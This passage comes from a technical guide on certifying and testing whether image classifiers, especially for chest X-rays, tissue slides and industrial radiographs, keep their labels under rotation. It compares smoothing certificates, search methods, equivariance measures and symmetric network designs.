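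They secure this with a second vote inside the first. For each random angle, the software adds noise to the rotated copy thousands of times and takes the majority label as that copy's vote. The same radius formula applies to this inner vote, but $\sigma$ is now the level of pixel noise and $r$ is an L2 distance. Certifying a CIFAR-10 photograph with 50 angles and 15,000 noisy copies per angle takes 750,000 runs of the network.

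The bound $E$ may fail for a small share $\rho$ of the random angles, so the method subtracts $\rho$ from $p$. In the example above, $\rho = 0.001$ would reduce the radius only from 24.6° to 24.1°. Training the classifier to handle noisy images is a much bigger drawback because it lowers accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that Fischer and colleagues trained for this purpose was 56% accurate before any voting, compared with 91% for the ordinary network.

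The certificate's meaning depends on how the developer obtains $E$. Estimating $E$ from a sample of training images gives a bound that should hold for most future images, about 99% in the tests on digits and CIFAR-10. Computing $E$ separately for each archived test image gives a smaller value and more certificates, but like the proofs described earlier, these certificates cover only the archived images.

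A hospital would more often want to know whether a scan that arrives already turned would have received the same label upright. The software doesn't have the upright original, so it works out the range of values each original pixel could have had and bounds the error for all of them. In one example, knowing that the turn was between 23° and 26° narrowed the range for a pixel's original value from 0–1 to 0.73–1. On handwritten digits turned by up to 10°, the voted classifier was correct for 82% of images, and for 81% the software could certify that the label matched the original's. It took about 25 seconds per digit. Fischer and colleagues report this test only for digits and discuss the difficulties with larger images separately.

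### Noise without extra rotations

*TSS* avoids the problem of repeated rotation by never turning the incoming scan. Its deployed classifier votes only over copies with random pixel noise. To certify a range, software turns an archived scan to angles $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$ and uses the noise vote at each one to find how large a pixel change the label can withstand. It then checks that every angle between them gives a picture close enough to one of those tested:

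$$\max_{\alpha}\,\min_i \left\| g_x(\alpha) - g_x(\alpha_i) \right\|_2 \;<\; \sigma\,\min_i \Phi^{-1}(p_i).$$

The left side is the largest distance from any rotated image to the nearest tested one. The right side is the smallest change that could alter the label at a tested angle. Here $p_i$ is the lower bound on the winning label's share at $\alpha_i$. The same label must win at all the tested angles.

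To bound the left side, the software compares pictures at a second, finer set of angles and calculates how fast the distance can change between them. This step uses only the images, not the network, so a developer who retrains the classifier can reuse the result. With 556 tested angles and 200 finer ones in each gap, it took less than two seconds per CIFAR-10 photograph. The noise votes take longer, with up to 10,000 at each angle, although the software stops counting once the label is secure and stops testing a scan as soon as one angle fails.

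The table gives certified fractions for both methods. For Fischer and colleagues, it uses the version with a separate $E$ for each test image.

| Images | Range | Fischer and colleagues | *TSS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±50° | 82% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 37% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 22% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet | ±30° | 16% (random turns only) | 30.4% |

On ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues saved computation by bounding the error at ten randomly chosen rotations instead of over the whole range. Their 16% figure therefore doesn't cover a rotation that someone picks to cause an error. The same limitation applies to their best-known result, certificates for ±30° on half the images in a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

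The TSS certificate on ImageNet covers every angle in the range, but the noise sharply reduces accuracy. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% of the upright photographs correctly.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Correct when upright | Certified for ±30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

The label is stable only under tiny pixel changes if there is too little noise, but too much noise prevents the network from recognising the photograph. At the best setting, the TSS classifier had 37.8% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, compared with 37.0% for the ordinary network. To get a guarantee, the developer would lose 28 percentage points of accuracy on upright images, with almost no improvement at the worst angles found.

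Both methods also apply a circular mask, which removes about 21% of a square image and has the drawback for chest X-rays mentioned earlier. Fischer and colleagues also blur the picture to reduce the interpolation error, which loses fine detail. Both teams found bugs in early versions of their software, and Fischer and colleagues had to correct published results. A developer should check certificates by searching for angles that contradict them.

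### Newer smoothing methods

*GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complex image changes, which it approximates with a small neural network. It certified fewer CIFAR-10 images than TSS for rotations within ±10°, 65.6% compared with 70.6%.

More recent papers address the accuracy of smoothing in general and the computation it requires. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the poor accuracy of smoothed classifiers to base networks that are not robust to noise. It builds on a technique in which a generative model cleans each noisy copy before the classifier processes it. Medical use would require checking that the cleaning step doesn't remove a faint lesion or add a false one.

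*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) develops certificates for networks that output a number, such as a disease score, instead of a class. By also using the gradient of the smoothed output, Zhang and Frank obtained tighter certificates than the previous best method on a task with rotated digits. These certificates may not cover rotation, though, because a network that estimates a digit's angle can have a guarantee that covers only small changes to pixel values.

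### Searching with the network's outputs alone

GeoRobust, the search method introduced earlier, needs no vote and does not change the classifier. For rotation, it splits each range of angles it selects into three equal parts and tests the middle of each. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* proves that this search eventually gets as close as desired to the true minimum margin if the margin's rate of change has a finite limit.

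The assumption is mild for the usual kinds of network, but the developer can't use it alone to decide when to stop the search, because the number of rounds needed depends on how fast the margin can change. If the margin can change by at most 2 per degree, or 40 over a range of 20°, the paper's formula gives about 400 rounds to guarantee a result within 0.1 of the true minimum. If the limit is 2,000 per degree, it gives about 400,000.

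GeoRobust therefore estimates the limit from the steepest slope between the angles it has tested. To estimate the minimum margin, it multiplies this slope by half the width of the part with the smallest margin and subtracts the result from that margin. Suppose the margins at −6.7°, 0° and 6.7° are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8. The steepest slope is 0.03 per degree and half the width of each part is 3.3°, so the estimated minimum is 0.7. This estimate is wrong if the margin dips below zero between 2° and 3°, where no angles were tested.

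More rounds make such a mistake less likely but cannot rule it out. A slope between two tested angles can never exceed the true limit, so the estimated limit is either too low or exactly right. The part of the angle range with the smallest tested margin may also not contain the true minimum. Unless the developer can exclude both problems, a positive estimate of the minimum margin does not prove robustness.

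On a standard 50-layer network with 74% accuracy on upright ImageNet photographs, GeoRobust classed 58% of the photographs as robust to rotations of up to ±20°, taking 2.4 seconds for each. A dense grid search found the same share, which is reassuring, although a grid can miss a narrow dip too.

The researchers also tested 18 ImageNet classifiers on combinations of rotation up to 20°, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and scaling up to 10%. The best, a large transformer, classified 85.6% of unaltered photographs correctly. It classified 65.6% correctly at the worst combination found, and GeoRobust's estimate was positive for 58.2%. For another transformer these figures were 80.2%, 34.6% and 13.2%. More than a fifth of all photographs were therefore undecided, because the transformer classified them correctly at the worst combination found but the estimate wasn't positive. Larger networks tended to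 do better, but a transformer with 88 million weights scored below a convolutional network with 24 million, so a developer can't infer robustness from size alone.

### Comparing the guarantees

The figures below are for CIFAR-10 photographs and rotations of ±10°.

| Method | What it establishes | Confidence per image | Classifier covered | Share of images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
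| Fischer and colleagues | Same label at every angle | 99% | Vote over angles and pixel noise | 37% | About 144 s |
| *TSS* | Same label at every angle | 99.9% | Vote over pixel noise | 70.6% | Usually under 200 s |
| GeoRobust | Positive margin, if its slope estimate is high enough and it searched the right part | None stated | Original network | 74.8% | 0.72 s |

The shares can't be used to rank the methods because the classifiers differ. GeoRobust ran on a network trained for TSS but without the vote, and its 74.8% is not strictly a certified fraction. The fastest exact verifier described earlier certified 65% of 100 photographs, taking 1.9 seconds for each, with certainty and without a vote, but on a smaller network.

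A 99% confidence level applies to each certificate separately, so among 300 certified scans, up to three certificates could be wrong on average. At 99.9% confidence, that limit falls to 0.3.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, states that smoothing certifies the smoothed classifier. A hospital that certifies the smoothed classifier but installs the original network has no certificate for the network it uses. If it installs the smoothed classifier, the developer has to measure sensitivity and false alarms again, because the earlier results are for the original network. The smoothed classifier also takes extra time on every scan, because it takes a vote over many turned copies. In Fischer and colleagues' test without certificates, 1,000 copies took 5.4 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and turning them took most of that time. A radiologist could wait that long,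 but a production line that moves one casting per second would need several computers.

Certifying archived scans is slower still. The GeoRobust paper cites about 1,200 seconds for TSS to certify one 224-pixel-wide ImageNet photograph. If that time is for rotations of ±30° and grows in proportion to the range, ±10° would take 400 seconds per image, or about 33 hours for 300 patients on one graphics card.

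At full resolution, computing time rises roughly with the fourth power of the image's width. In a radiograph 1,024 pixels wide, each run of the network handles about 21 times as many pixels. The tested angles also have to be about 21 times closer together, because rotation moves the edge further and more pixels contribute to the distance. Checking one scan would take about two days. This estimate assumes that neighbouring pixels differ as much as in a photograph, so a smoother radiograph would take less time.

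### Certificates for medical images

All the rotation results above come from digits and everyday photographs. Researchers have also applied certification to medical images, but against changes other than rotation.

Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, present PromptSmooth++, which applies randomized smoothing to models trained on medical images paired with text. Such models lose accuracy on noisy images, which makes the vote over noisy copies unreliable. One version of PromptSmooth++ uses a few labelled examples to adjust the text and visual prompts, small inputs that steer the model. The other needs no labelled examples and trains a small set of extra weights on noisy copies of the image being read. The researchers report higher certified accuracy across several models and types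 of scan. The noise acts on pixel values, so the certificates cover small changes to those values, not rotation.

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, address calibration, meaning how well a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a classifier is 85% confident on average for a group of scans but correct for only 80% of them, its calibration error is 0.05. CalCErt groups scans by confidence and bounds the error that each group could have after a pixel change of L2 size up to $R$:

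$$\text{error after the change} \;\le\; \text{measured error} + \varepsilon + L R.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ allows for the limited number of scans, and $L$ is the most that the classifier's confidence can change per unit of distance. With a measured error of 0.05, 1,000 scans in the group, $L = 0.5$ and $R = 0.1$, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.05 + 0.043 + 0.05, or about 0.14.

CalCErt estimates $L$ from the slope of the confidence at the original scan, but the slope may be steeper nearby. The bound is therefore an approximation, and it sometimes failed in tests on 11 sets of small medical images. When the test images resembled those used to set the bound, it held for 90% to 99% of the groups. With a standard convolutional network, it held for only 23% to 57% of groups on three sets of organ images that differed from the training data. The bounds were also loose, differing from the actual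 error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average for the two smaller transformers tested when the images were similar.

Fillioux and colleagues' guarantee does not cover rotation or ensure that the label stays the same. Their tests used $R = 0.1$, and even a slight rotation exceeds that distance on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier interpolation example, a 1° rotation changed one pixel by about 0.105, so that pixel's change alone exceeded $R$.

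## Checking how rotation acts inside the network

When rotating a scan by 6° changes its label, the output doesn't show which layer caused the change. Comparing each layer's features before and after the rotation can help find it. A developer may also hope that if the features change in an orderly way under rotation, the label will hold on untested scans and angles. Mathematics supports this at quarter turns for some networks with built-in rotational symmetry, but the evidence is much weaker for networks that learned their stability from examples.

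### Comparing features before and after a turn

The simplest measurement is a distance. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers that one layer produces for scan $x$. The developer runs the network on the upright scan and on a copy rotated by $\theta$, then computes

$$d(\theta) = \frac{\lVert h(g_x(\theta)) - h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)\rVert},$$

where the double bars stand for L2 length. A value of 0.3 means little on its own, so it helps to measure the distance between different patients too. If two patients' scans are typically 0.4 apart, a turn that moves the features by 0.3 changes them almost as much as swapping the patient would.

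This distance suits the last layers, whose features should ideally be invariant. *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?* (2024) examined large networks whose features other developers reuse to classify tissue images. The networks trained on rotated copies of images had more invariant features than the others.

In early layers a large distance is normal, because a map of edges should turn with the scan. There the developer rotates the upright scan's feature map by $\theta$ before comparing. If $T_\theta$ is the expected transformation, the equivariance error is

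$$e(\theta) = \frac{\lVert h(g_x(\theta)) - T_\theta\,h(x)\rVert}{\lVert T_\theta\,h(x)\rVert}.$$

Li and Cheng (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance*, fix the expected transformation in advance and compute an error of this kind after training. They warn that a low error alone is not enough. A network that produces almost the same features for every image also has a low error, but it is useless as a classifier.

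Rotating a feature map adds interpolation error. Many networks shrink a 224-pixel-wide image to a map of 7 by 7 cells by the last convolutional layer. A 5° turn moves the middle of that map's edge by about a quarter of a cell, so much of the measured error may come from interpolation. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) tested a network with built-in rotational symmetry and measured an error of zero at 90° and 0.134 at about 115°, where the rotated pixels no longer line up with the grid.

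### When the expected transformation is unknown

A trained network may transform its features in a regular way that nobody specified. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, proposed estimating the transformation from data. In its simplest form, the developer collects the features of many scans before and after the same turn and finds the matrix $A$ that minimises

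$$\sum_i \lVert A\,h(x_i) - h(g_{x_i}(\theta))\rVert^2.$$

If $A$ is close to the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged, the layer is nearly invariant. If $A$ is far from the identity but still predicts the rotated features well, the layer is close to equivariant.

The developer has to test the fitted map $A$ on patients whose scans were not used to fit it. For a layer with 768 features, $A$ has 589,824 entries, so with 300 scans it can usually fit even random numbers perfectly. The developer can also apply the map for 5° twice and compare the result with the map for 10°. The two should nearly agree if the features follow the rotation.

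*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) criticises Lenc and Vedaldi's measure as hard to interpret and limited to affine maps (linear maps plus a constant). Schlesinger and colleagues show why the limit to affine maps matters by adding squared quantities to the features of an exactly equivariant filter. The new features before and after a quarter turn still determined each other exactly, but no linear map connected them. The fitted maps left errors of about 0.7, which a developer could mistake for a lack of structure.

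Schlesinger and colleagues prefer centred kernel alignment (CKA), which needs no fitted map. The developer subtracts the average features, then makes one table of how similar each pair of scans is and another for the rotated copies. CKA is 1 if the two tables match up to an overall scale, and lower otherwise. If rotating the scans only turns or reflects their features, preserving all lengths and angles, CKA must be 1. A lower value rules out this kind of equivariance, but a value of 1 does not establish it.

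Reporting only CKA in a certification file can also leave damage undetected. When the researchers discarded part of a feature map, the equivariance error rose from 0.134 to 0.217, but CKA stayed at 0.999 because the damage altered every image's features slightly and barely changed the similarities between images.

A probe tests whether a layer still holds information about the rotation angle. The developer freezes the network, rotates scans by known angles, trains a small model (the probe) to predict the angle from the layer's features, and tests it on scans from other patients. Every scan needs a circular mask, because the probe may otherwise predict the angle from the black corners that rotation creates. Accurate predictions show that the layer holds the information, though the final layer may not use it. If the predictions are poor, the probe may just be too simple.

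Measurements like these can also show where stability arises. *SEIS* (2026) scores equivariance and invariance separately at each layer. In the networks tested, equivariance fell and invariance rose towards the deeper layers. Training on altered copies, including rotated ones, raised both scores. In one network, the invariance score at the narrowest layer rose from about 0.09 to 0.18.

### The start of a turn

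Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure what happens as a scan just begins to turn. They rotate the image by $\theta$, run the network, rotate the feature map back, and take the rate of change at zero:

$$\mathcal{L}h(x) = \left.\frac{d}{d\theta}\,T_\theta^{-1}\,h(g_x(\theta))\right|_{\theta=0}.$$

For an equivariant layer, rotating the output back undoes the effect of rotating the input, so the Lie derivative is zero. Class scores don't need to be rotated back, so their Lie derivative is how fast they change as the image rotates. The local equivariance error is the squared derivative, averaged over images and divided by the number of outputs.

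The derivative is a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the error the layer introduces, multiplied by how strongly later layers amplify it. If a layer introduces an error of 0.02 per degree and later layers triple it, that layer contributes 0.06 per degree to the output. Contributions from different layers can cancel, so the layer with the largest contribution is a place to start looking but may not be the only cause of a label change.

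In convolutional networks, much of the error came from layers that shrink the feature map and from nonlinear functions. In transformers, the first step, which cuts the picture into patches, contributed the most. For one standard convolutional network, each source's share of the error was almost the same for rotations as for shifts. Gruver and colleagues conclude that the main cause is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the pixel grid turns into a false coarse pattern. For example, if a feature map has alternating bright and dark columns, keeping every second column leaves it all bright, but shifting the map by one column first leaves it all dark.

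Gruver and colleagues tested 410 classifiers and found that more accurate ones tended to have smaller errors, whatever their design. But the errors were larger on test photographs than on training photographs, and larger still on tissue and retinal images, which look quite different from photographs. A hospital that builds on a network trained on photographs should therefore repeat the measurement on its own scans.

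The local error also requires the right choice of $T_\theta$. Schlesinger and colleagues compared four networks that process sets of points rather than images. The local error was highest (1.00) for a provably equivariant network, because it was computed with the wrong $T_\theta$, and lowest (0.25) for an untrained network, because that network's features were nearly constant. CKA ranked the two in the correct order.

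A small derivative at 0° does not show how the network behaves at 8°. Gruver and colleagues prove that a network is equivariant at every angle if its derivative is zero for every image. That result does not apply here, because an experiment covers only a sample of images and an ordinary network's derivative is not zero.

### From features to the margin

In many classifiers the last layer is linear, which makes it easy to relate feature movement to the label. If $w_i$ holds the weights for class $i$ and $b_i$ is a constant, the score is $f_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$. Suppose a turn changes the features from $h$ to $h'$. The correct class's lead over a rival $j$ changes by $(w_c - w_j)\cdot(h'-h)$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

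$$\lvert (w_c - w_j)\cdot(h'-h)\rvert \;\le\; \lVert w_c - w_j\rVert\,\lVert h'-h\rVert.$$

If the weight difference has length 1.5 and the features move by 0.9, the lead changes by at most 1.35, so a lead of 2.0 remains at least 0.65 after the rotation.

The developer has to repeat this for every rival, including those further behind. Suppose a second rival trails by 2.6, but its weight difference has length 3.2. The bound allows a change of 2.88, so it doesn't rule out this rival overtaking the correct class.

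The lead may change much less than the bound allows, because only feature movement along the weight difference affects it. Features can move a long way at right angles to the weight difference without changing the lead, so a large feature distance doesn't prove that a scan is at risk.

Once the developer has measured the features at a given angle, running the last layer on them gives the exact margin with almost no computation. The bound is more useful when the last layer hasn't been chosen yet. A team that trains several last layers on one frozen network can use it to see which ones have weights large enough for a small change in the features to change the label.

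None of this covers the angles between the measured ones. If the features have moved by 0.9 at both 5° and 6°, they could still move by 3 at 5.4°, and the bound on the change in the lead would then be 4.5. As with the margin, covering these angles requires a proven limit on how fast the features can move. With a limit of 0.4 per degree, they would move by at most 1.1 anywhere between 5° and 6°, and the lead would be at least 0.35. A limit estimated from the measured angles would have the same weakness as GeoRobust's estimated slope.

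### Networks with the symmetry built in

A network can be exactly equivariant to quarter turns by design. Its first layer applies each kernel in four orientations, which gives four feature maps. When the scan rotates by a quarter turn, each map rotates with it and moves to the next position in the cycle of four. The following layers use weights that depend only on the maps' relative positions in this cycle, so their outputs rotate and shift in the same way.

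An invariant output stage then removes the orientation. If the four maps, averaged over all positions, give 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, then after a quarter turn they give 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3. The average of the four is 0.35 both times, so a classifier that uses only such averages gives the same scores.

*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a network is exactly equivariant only if every layer is equivariant, and a detail as small as the picture's width can break this. If a layer places its kernel on every second pixel of a picture eight pixels wide, it uses positions 0, 2, 4 and 6. A half turn sends these to 7, 5, 3 and 1, so the kernel lands on none of the same pixels. In a picture nine pixels wide, the layer uses positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which a half turn maps onto one another, so the symmetry is preserved.

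If every layer passes, the scores are the same at all four quarter turns for every square image, apart from rounding error. This guarantee covers future patients' scans as well as archived ones, unlike a certificate for a single image. The developer still has to test the software, because the theorem assumes the code is correct.

Exact symmetry under quarter turns guarantees nothing at 4°, because the scan's edges fall between the kernel's four orientations and the software has to interpolate. Adding more orientations narrows the gaps between them but does not reduce the need to interpolate. Quarter-turn symmetry therefore does not prove any part of the requirement for a chest X-ray classifier that must be robust to rotations within ±10°.

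It is more useful for tissue slides or castings that can arrive at any angle. Rotating a square picture by 94° gives the same pixels as rotating it by 4° and then by a quarter turn, provided the padding is the same on all sides. If the output is exactly invariant to quarter turns, tests or proofs from −45° to +45° cover the full circle with a quarter of the computation.

### Built-in symmetry or rotated training copies

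The usual alternative is augmentation, which adds rotated copies of the training images to the training set. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* notes that augmentation can work very well in practice, but that the learned equivariance is inexact and may fail on inputs unlike the training data.

*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) tested how much augmentation helps, using everyday photographs and a network that reads image patches in sequence. After training with rotations of up to 180° either way, the standard network still had an equivariance error of 0.18, and its accuracy at the four quarter turns ranged from 85.0% to 86.5%. Augmentation also lowered its accuracy on upright photographs from 88.0% to 86.5%. The accuracy of a version with built-in symmetry stayed between 88.4% and 88.6% at every level of augmentation tested.

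*Benefit of Structured Representations* found that quarter-turned training copies lowered accuracy by 7.71 points. It also tested building rotation into the network instead. ConvNeXt-C4, a version of the standard convolutional network ConvNeXt, divides its 768 final features into four blocks of 192, one per orientation. Trained from scratch, it was more accurate than the original on all nine datasets, by 10.26 points on average, with about a sixth of the parameters.

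The advantage shrank by about 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in training images, and the fitted trend reaches zero at roughly 267,000 images. When both networks were pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt-C4 finished 2.84 points behind. Hospitals often start from a pre-trained network, so the 10.26-point gain may not apply to them.

PCam, the only medical dataset of the nine, consists of small pathology images, and the task is to detect cancer that has spread. The gain from scratch was small, from 83.2% to 85.0% accuracy. Orientation carries no information in these images, and training already exposed the standard network to half turns because it used both horizontal and vertical flips. After pre-training, the standard network scored 90.4% and ConvNeXt-C4 scored 90.0%, a smaller gap than the variation between training runs.

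Among the networks trained from scratch, ConvNeXt-C4 kept its lead when the researchers tested them on tissue from other hospitals. It was 2.25 points more accurate overall and ahead on nine of ten slides. Augmentation with rotations of up to 30° lowered the standard network's accuracy on PCam to 78.6%. All these figures are for images in their stored orientation, so they show how each method affects accuracy but not how often rotating an image changes its label.

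Augmentation can also come close to built-in symmetry. Gruver and colleagues took a pre-trained transformer with no built-in rotational symmetry and trained it further on handwritten digits rotated to every angle. Its error rate was 1.14%, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for six networks designed for rotation. Digits are an easy case, though, and the test images had the same range of angles as the training images.

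### Symmetric kernels on medical images

Du and colleagues designed SRE-Conv, a network with kernels whose weights depend only on distance from the centre. A 9 by 9 pixel kernel has six adjustable weights, arranged in rings, instead of 81. Quarter turns and flips leave the kernel unchanged, and other rotations change it only slightly. Du and colleagues also removed every convolution that skips positions, for the reason given above.

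Their test of ordinary networks, described earlier, also included SRE-Conv. It covered 16 tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. Six of the tasks used 3D scans, which were turned in steps of 30° about each axis. The table shows accuracy on five of the 16 tasks.

| Task | Ordinary, upright | Ordinary, rotated | SRE-Conv, upright | SRE-Conv, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays | 93.3% | 77.4% | 90.6% | 90.2% |
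| Tissue slides | 89.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| Retinal cross-sections | 76.4% | 33.5% | 76.8% | 52.2% |
| Organs (3D) | 95.7% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Fractures (3D) | 54.6% | 43.5% | 58.8% | 45.7% |

SRE-Conv beat the ordinary network on the rotated images in all 16 tasks, and its accuracy on pneumonia images barely fell with rotation. But on retinal images its accuracy fell by almost 25 points, despite its built-in symmetry. Padding, interpolation and the approximate symmetry of the kernels could all contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Du and colleagues report no significant difference between upright and rotated accuracy across the ten flat datasets (p = 0.11), but with so few datasets, an average can hide a large failure on one.

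SRE-Conv lost 21 points on the 3D organ scans when they were upright. Organs in these scans always face the same way, and the symmetric kernels make that orientation hard for the network to use. The kernels also make the network give an image and its mirror image the same label. A chest X-ray classifier of this kind could not detect situs inversus, in which the organs are mirrored left to right, from the anatomy alone.

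Another network in the comparison had kernels in four orientations, like the design described earlier. It scored 69.9% on pneumonia X-rays rotated in steps of 10°, below the ordinary network's 77.4%, so the quarter-turn kernels gave it no advantage at angles between quarter turns.

Du and colleagues also compared feature maps by eye. They rotated images in steps of 60°, averaged the first layer's maps and rotated them back. SRE-Conv's maps looked alike at every angle, while the ordinary network's changed dramatically. They report that even a small rotation caused this change, but the smallest rotation in the comparison was 60°. The comparison also covers only selected images and the first layer, which is far from the output layer that predicts the label.

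### Relevance maps for silicon wafers

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2023) built rotational symmetry into the input of an industrial classifier in *Wafer map failure pattern classification using geometric transformation-invariant convolutional neural network*. A wafer map shows which chips on a silicon wafer failed their electrical tests. The pattern of failures, such as a ring or a scratch, points to the faulty production step, and its label should be the same at any angle.

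Before classification, software applies the Radon transform to the wafer map. It adds up the values along parallel lines in one direction, stores the sums as a column, and repeats this for other directions. Rotating the wafer shifts the columns sideways, so a convolutional network, which handles shifts fairly well, can classify the result. The full version also applies its kernels both as they are and flipped, to handle mirrored patterns.

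With 6,400 training maps, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 82.5% on the original maps to 77.8% on maps rotated by quarter turns. With the Radon transform, it fell from 90.2% to 87.8%. This loss is about half as large, but an exactly invariant classifier would have lost no accuracy. One likely reason for the remaining loss is that the final layers use separate weights for each position, so a shift can still change the scores. Columns shifted off one side also reappear on the other, which ordinary convolution doesn't account for.

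Jeong and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to see which parts of the wafer affected the label. This method distributes the class score backwards, layer by layer, until every input value has a relevance score. For the Radon network, these scores belong to the columns of sums, so the researchers applied the inverse transform to draw them on the wafer. As the wafer turned, the highlighted area stayed on the defect in the Radon network but moved to various other places in the ordinary network.

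This suggests that the Radon network relied on the defect at each angle shown, which accuracy alone can't reveal. But the comparison was visual and used example wafers. A developer who wants to use relevance maps as evidence should rotate each map back and calculate, for example, the share of relevance inside the defect's outline. Even a perfect match wouldn't guarantee that the label stays the same, because the score can fall below the alert threshold while the same area stays highlighted.

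### Are structured features better evidence than stable labels?

A network may give the scans of 300 test patients the same labels after rotation because it has learned separate responses to the rotations it saw in training. If its features instead follow one rule for all images, there is more reason to expect its labels to stay the same when scans from new patients are rotated.

*Benefit of Structured Representations* tests this idea directly. The researchers froze their trained networks, rotated the images by quarter turns, and measured how much of the effect on the features a linear map could explain. They also counted how many predictions stayed the same.

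| Network | Explained by a linear map | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 66% |
| Standard, with rotated training copies | 37% | 90% |
| ConvNeXt-C4 | 96% | 69% |

ConvNeXt-C4 is far ahead on the structure measure, but a quarter turn changed 31% of its predictions. This happens because its output stage has separate weights for each of the four orientation blocks. A quarter turn moves the blocks around, so each block gets different weights. Replacing the four sets of weights with their average makes the scores exactly invariant to quarter turns, but it lowered accuracy by 9.19 points in networks trained from scratch and 4.90 points in pre-trained ones. On PCam the difference was minimal.

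The low figure for augmentation is harder to interpret because the study's appendix describes the explained share as "feature variance" in one sentence and "feature transformation" in another, and these can differ greatly. If rotating the image barely changes the features, a map that leaves them unchanged explains nearly all the variance of the rotated features but none of the small change. In that case, a figure of 37% would mean considerable disorder if it measures variance, but possibly very little if it measures the transformation. The figure could also be low because the network follows a regular but nonlinear rule, as the squared features do in Schlesinger and colleagues' experiment.

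The appendix also omits how the researchers fitted the map and whether they tested it on separate images. An exactly equivariant network should reach 100%, since reordering four blocks is a linear map, but the missing 4% is unexplained. The probe used only quarter turns, so it can't show how any of the three networks behaves at 4°.

Measurements of how features transform under rotation have the same limits as measurements of predicted labels, because both cover only a finite set of images and angles. Li and Cheng therefore distinguish three claims: that predictions stay accurate, that features transform consistently, and that equivariance is certain over a whole range of angles. Their network improved accuracy on rotated photographs by 1.34 points, but its equivariance error fell only from 0.98 to 0.83, which is still far from equivariant.

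If the requirement is that the label stay the same under rotation, a classifier fails when its label changes at any tested angle, however orderly its features are. Built-in symmetry is stronger evidence than a passed test only when the whole path from scan to label is exactly invariant, which in practice means quarter turns. For other angles, and for networks that learned their stability, feature measurements are best used to decide what to test next. Scans whose features move unusually far should be tested at more closely spaced angles, and a layer where the error suddenly rises is the first place to look for a fault. Unlike ordinary augmentation, training against a verifier's bounds makes it easier to prove that the label stays the same between tested angles.

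## When the patient, part or detector turns instead of the picture

The tests and proofs described so far apply to finished scans rotated in software. If the patient or part turns before the exposure, the scanner can record an image that no rotation of the original scan would produce, and a certificate for digital rotation doesn't cover that image.

### What turning an object does to a radiograph

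An X-ray source sends rays through the object to a detector. Each pixel records how much of the beam is left after the material along one ray has absorbed or scattered the rest:

$$I = I_0 \exp\!\left(-\int \mu(s)\,ds\right).$$

Here $I_0$ is the intensity with no object in the way, and $\mu(s)$ measures how strongly the material at distance $s$ along the ray weakens the beam. The integral adds up this weakening along the whole ray, so the pixel holds no information about depth.

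Suppose the rays are parallel and two small dense spots lie on the same ray, 100 mm apart. The radiograph shows them as one spot. If the object turns by 5° about an axis at right angles to the rays, the spots separate in the radiograph by 100 × sin 5°, or 8.7 mm. Two spots only 1 mm apart would give the same upright radiograph, but after the turn they would appear less than 0.1 mm apart. The turned radiograph therefore can't be computed from the upright one alone. A verifier that has only the upright radiograph would have to allow for every object that could have produced it, and the resulting bounds would be too wide to prove anything.

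The collarbone check described earlier relies on this shift, because the inner ends of the collarbones are at the front of the chest and the bony tips of the spine are at the back. According to Radiology Masterclass' teaching page *Chest X-ray Quality*, an unnoticed turn can mislead a reader about the outline of the heart, the position of the windpipe and the appearance of the lungs.

A fine crack becomes fainter in the image as it tilts away from the beam. When the beam runs straight down a crack 2 mm deep and 0.05 mm wide, a ray can pass through 2 mm of empty gap. Once the part tilts by more than about 1.4°, no ray can travel the full depth without entering the metal. The longest path through the gap is then the crack's width divided by the sine of the angle, which at 5° is 0.05/0.087, or about 0.57 mm. If each millimetre of metal removes 5% of the beam, the crack is 10.8% brighter than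 its surroundings when aligned and 3.0% brighter at 5°.

At 5°, the crack's image also widens from 0.05 mm to 0.22 mm. A detector with pixels 0.2 mm wide averages the aligned crack with the solid metal beside it and records the equivalent of 0.5 mm of gap. It records about 0.49 mm at 5° and 0.19 mm at 15°. This detector loses little in the first 5° because averaging had already removed most of the contrast when the crack was aligned.

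Whether a crack stays visible also depends on the direction of the turn. If the part turns about an axis perpendicular to the crack's plane, the beam stays within that plane and the crack remains visible. Tilting the part can also reveal a crack that was previously out of line with the beam. The requirement therefore has to state whether the correct label describes the part or the picture. If it describes the part, "cracked" is correct at every angle, even when the picture shows no sign of the crack.

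### Which turns software can reproduce

If the detector turns about an axis perpendicular to its surface, the total attenuation along each ray stays the same, so the image rotates in-plane. Digital rotation reproduces this except for interpolation errors and differences at the corners.

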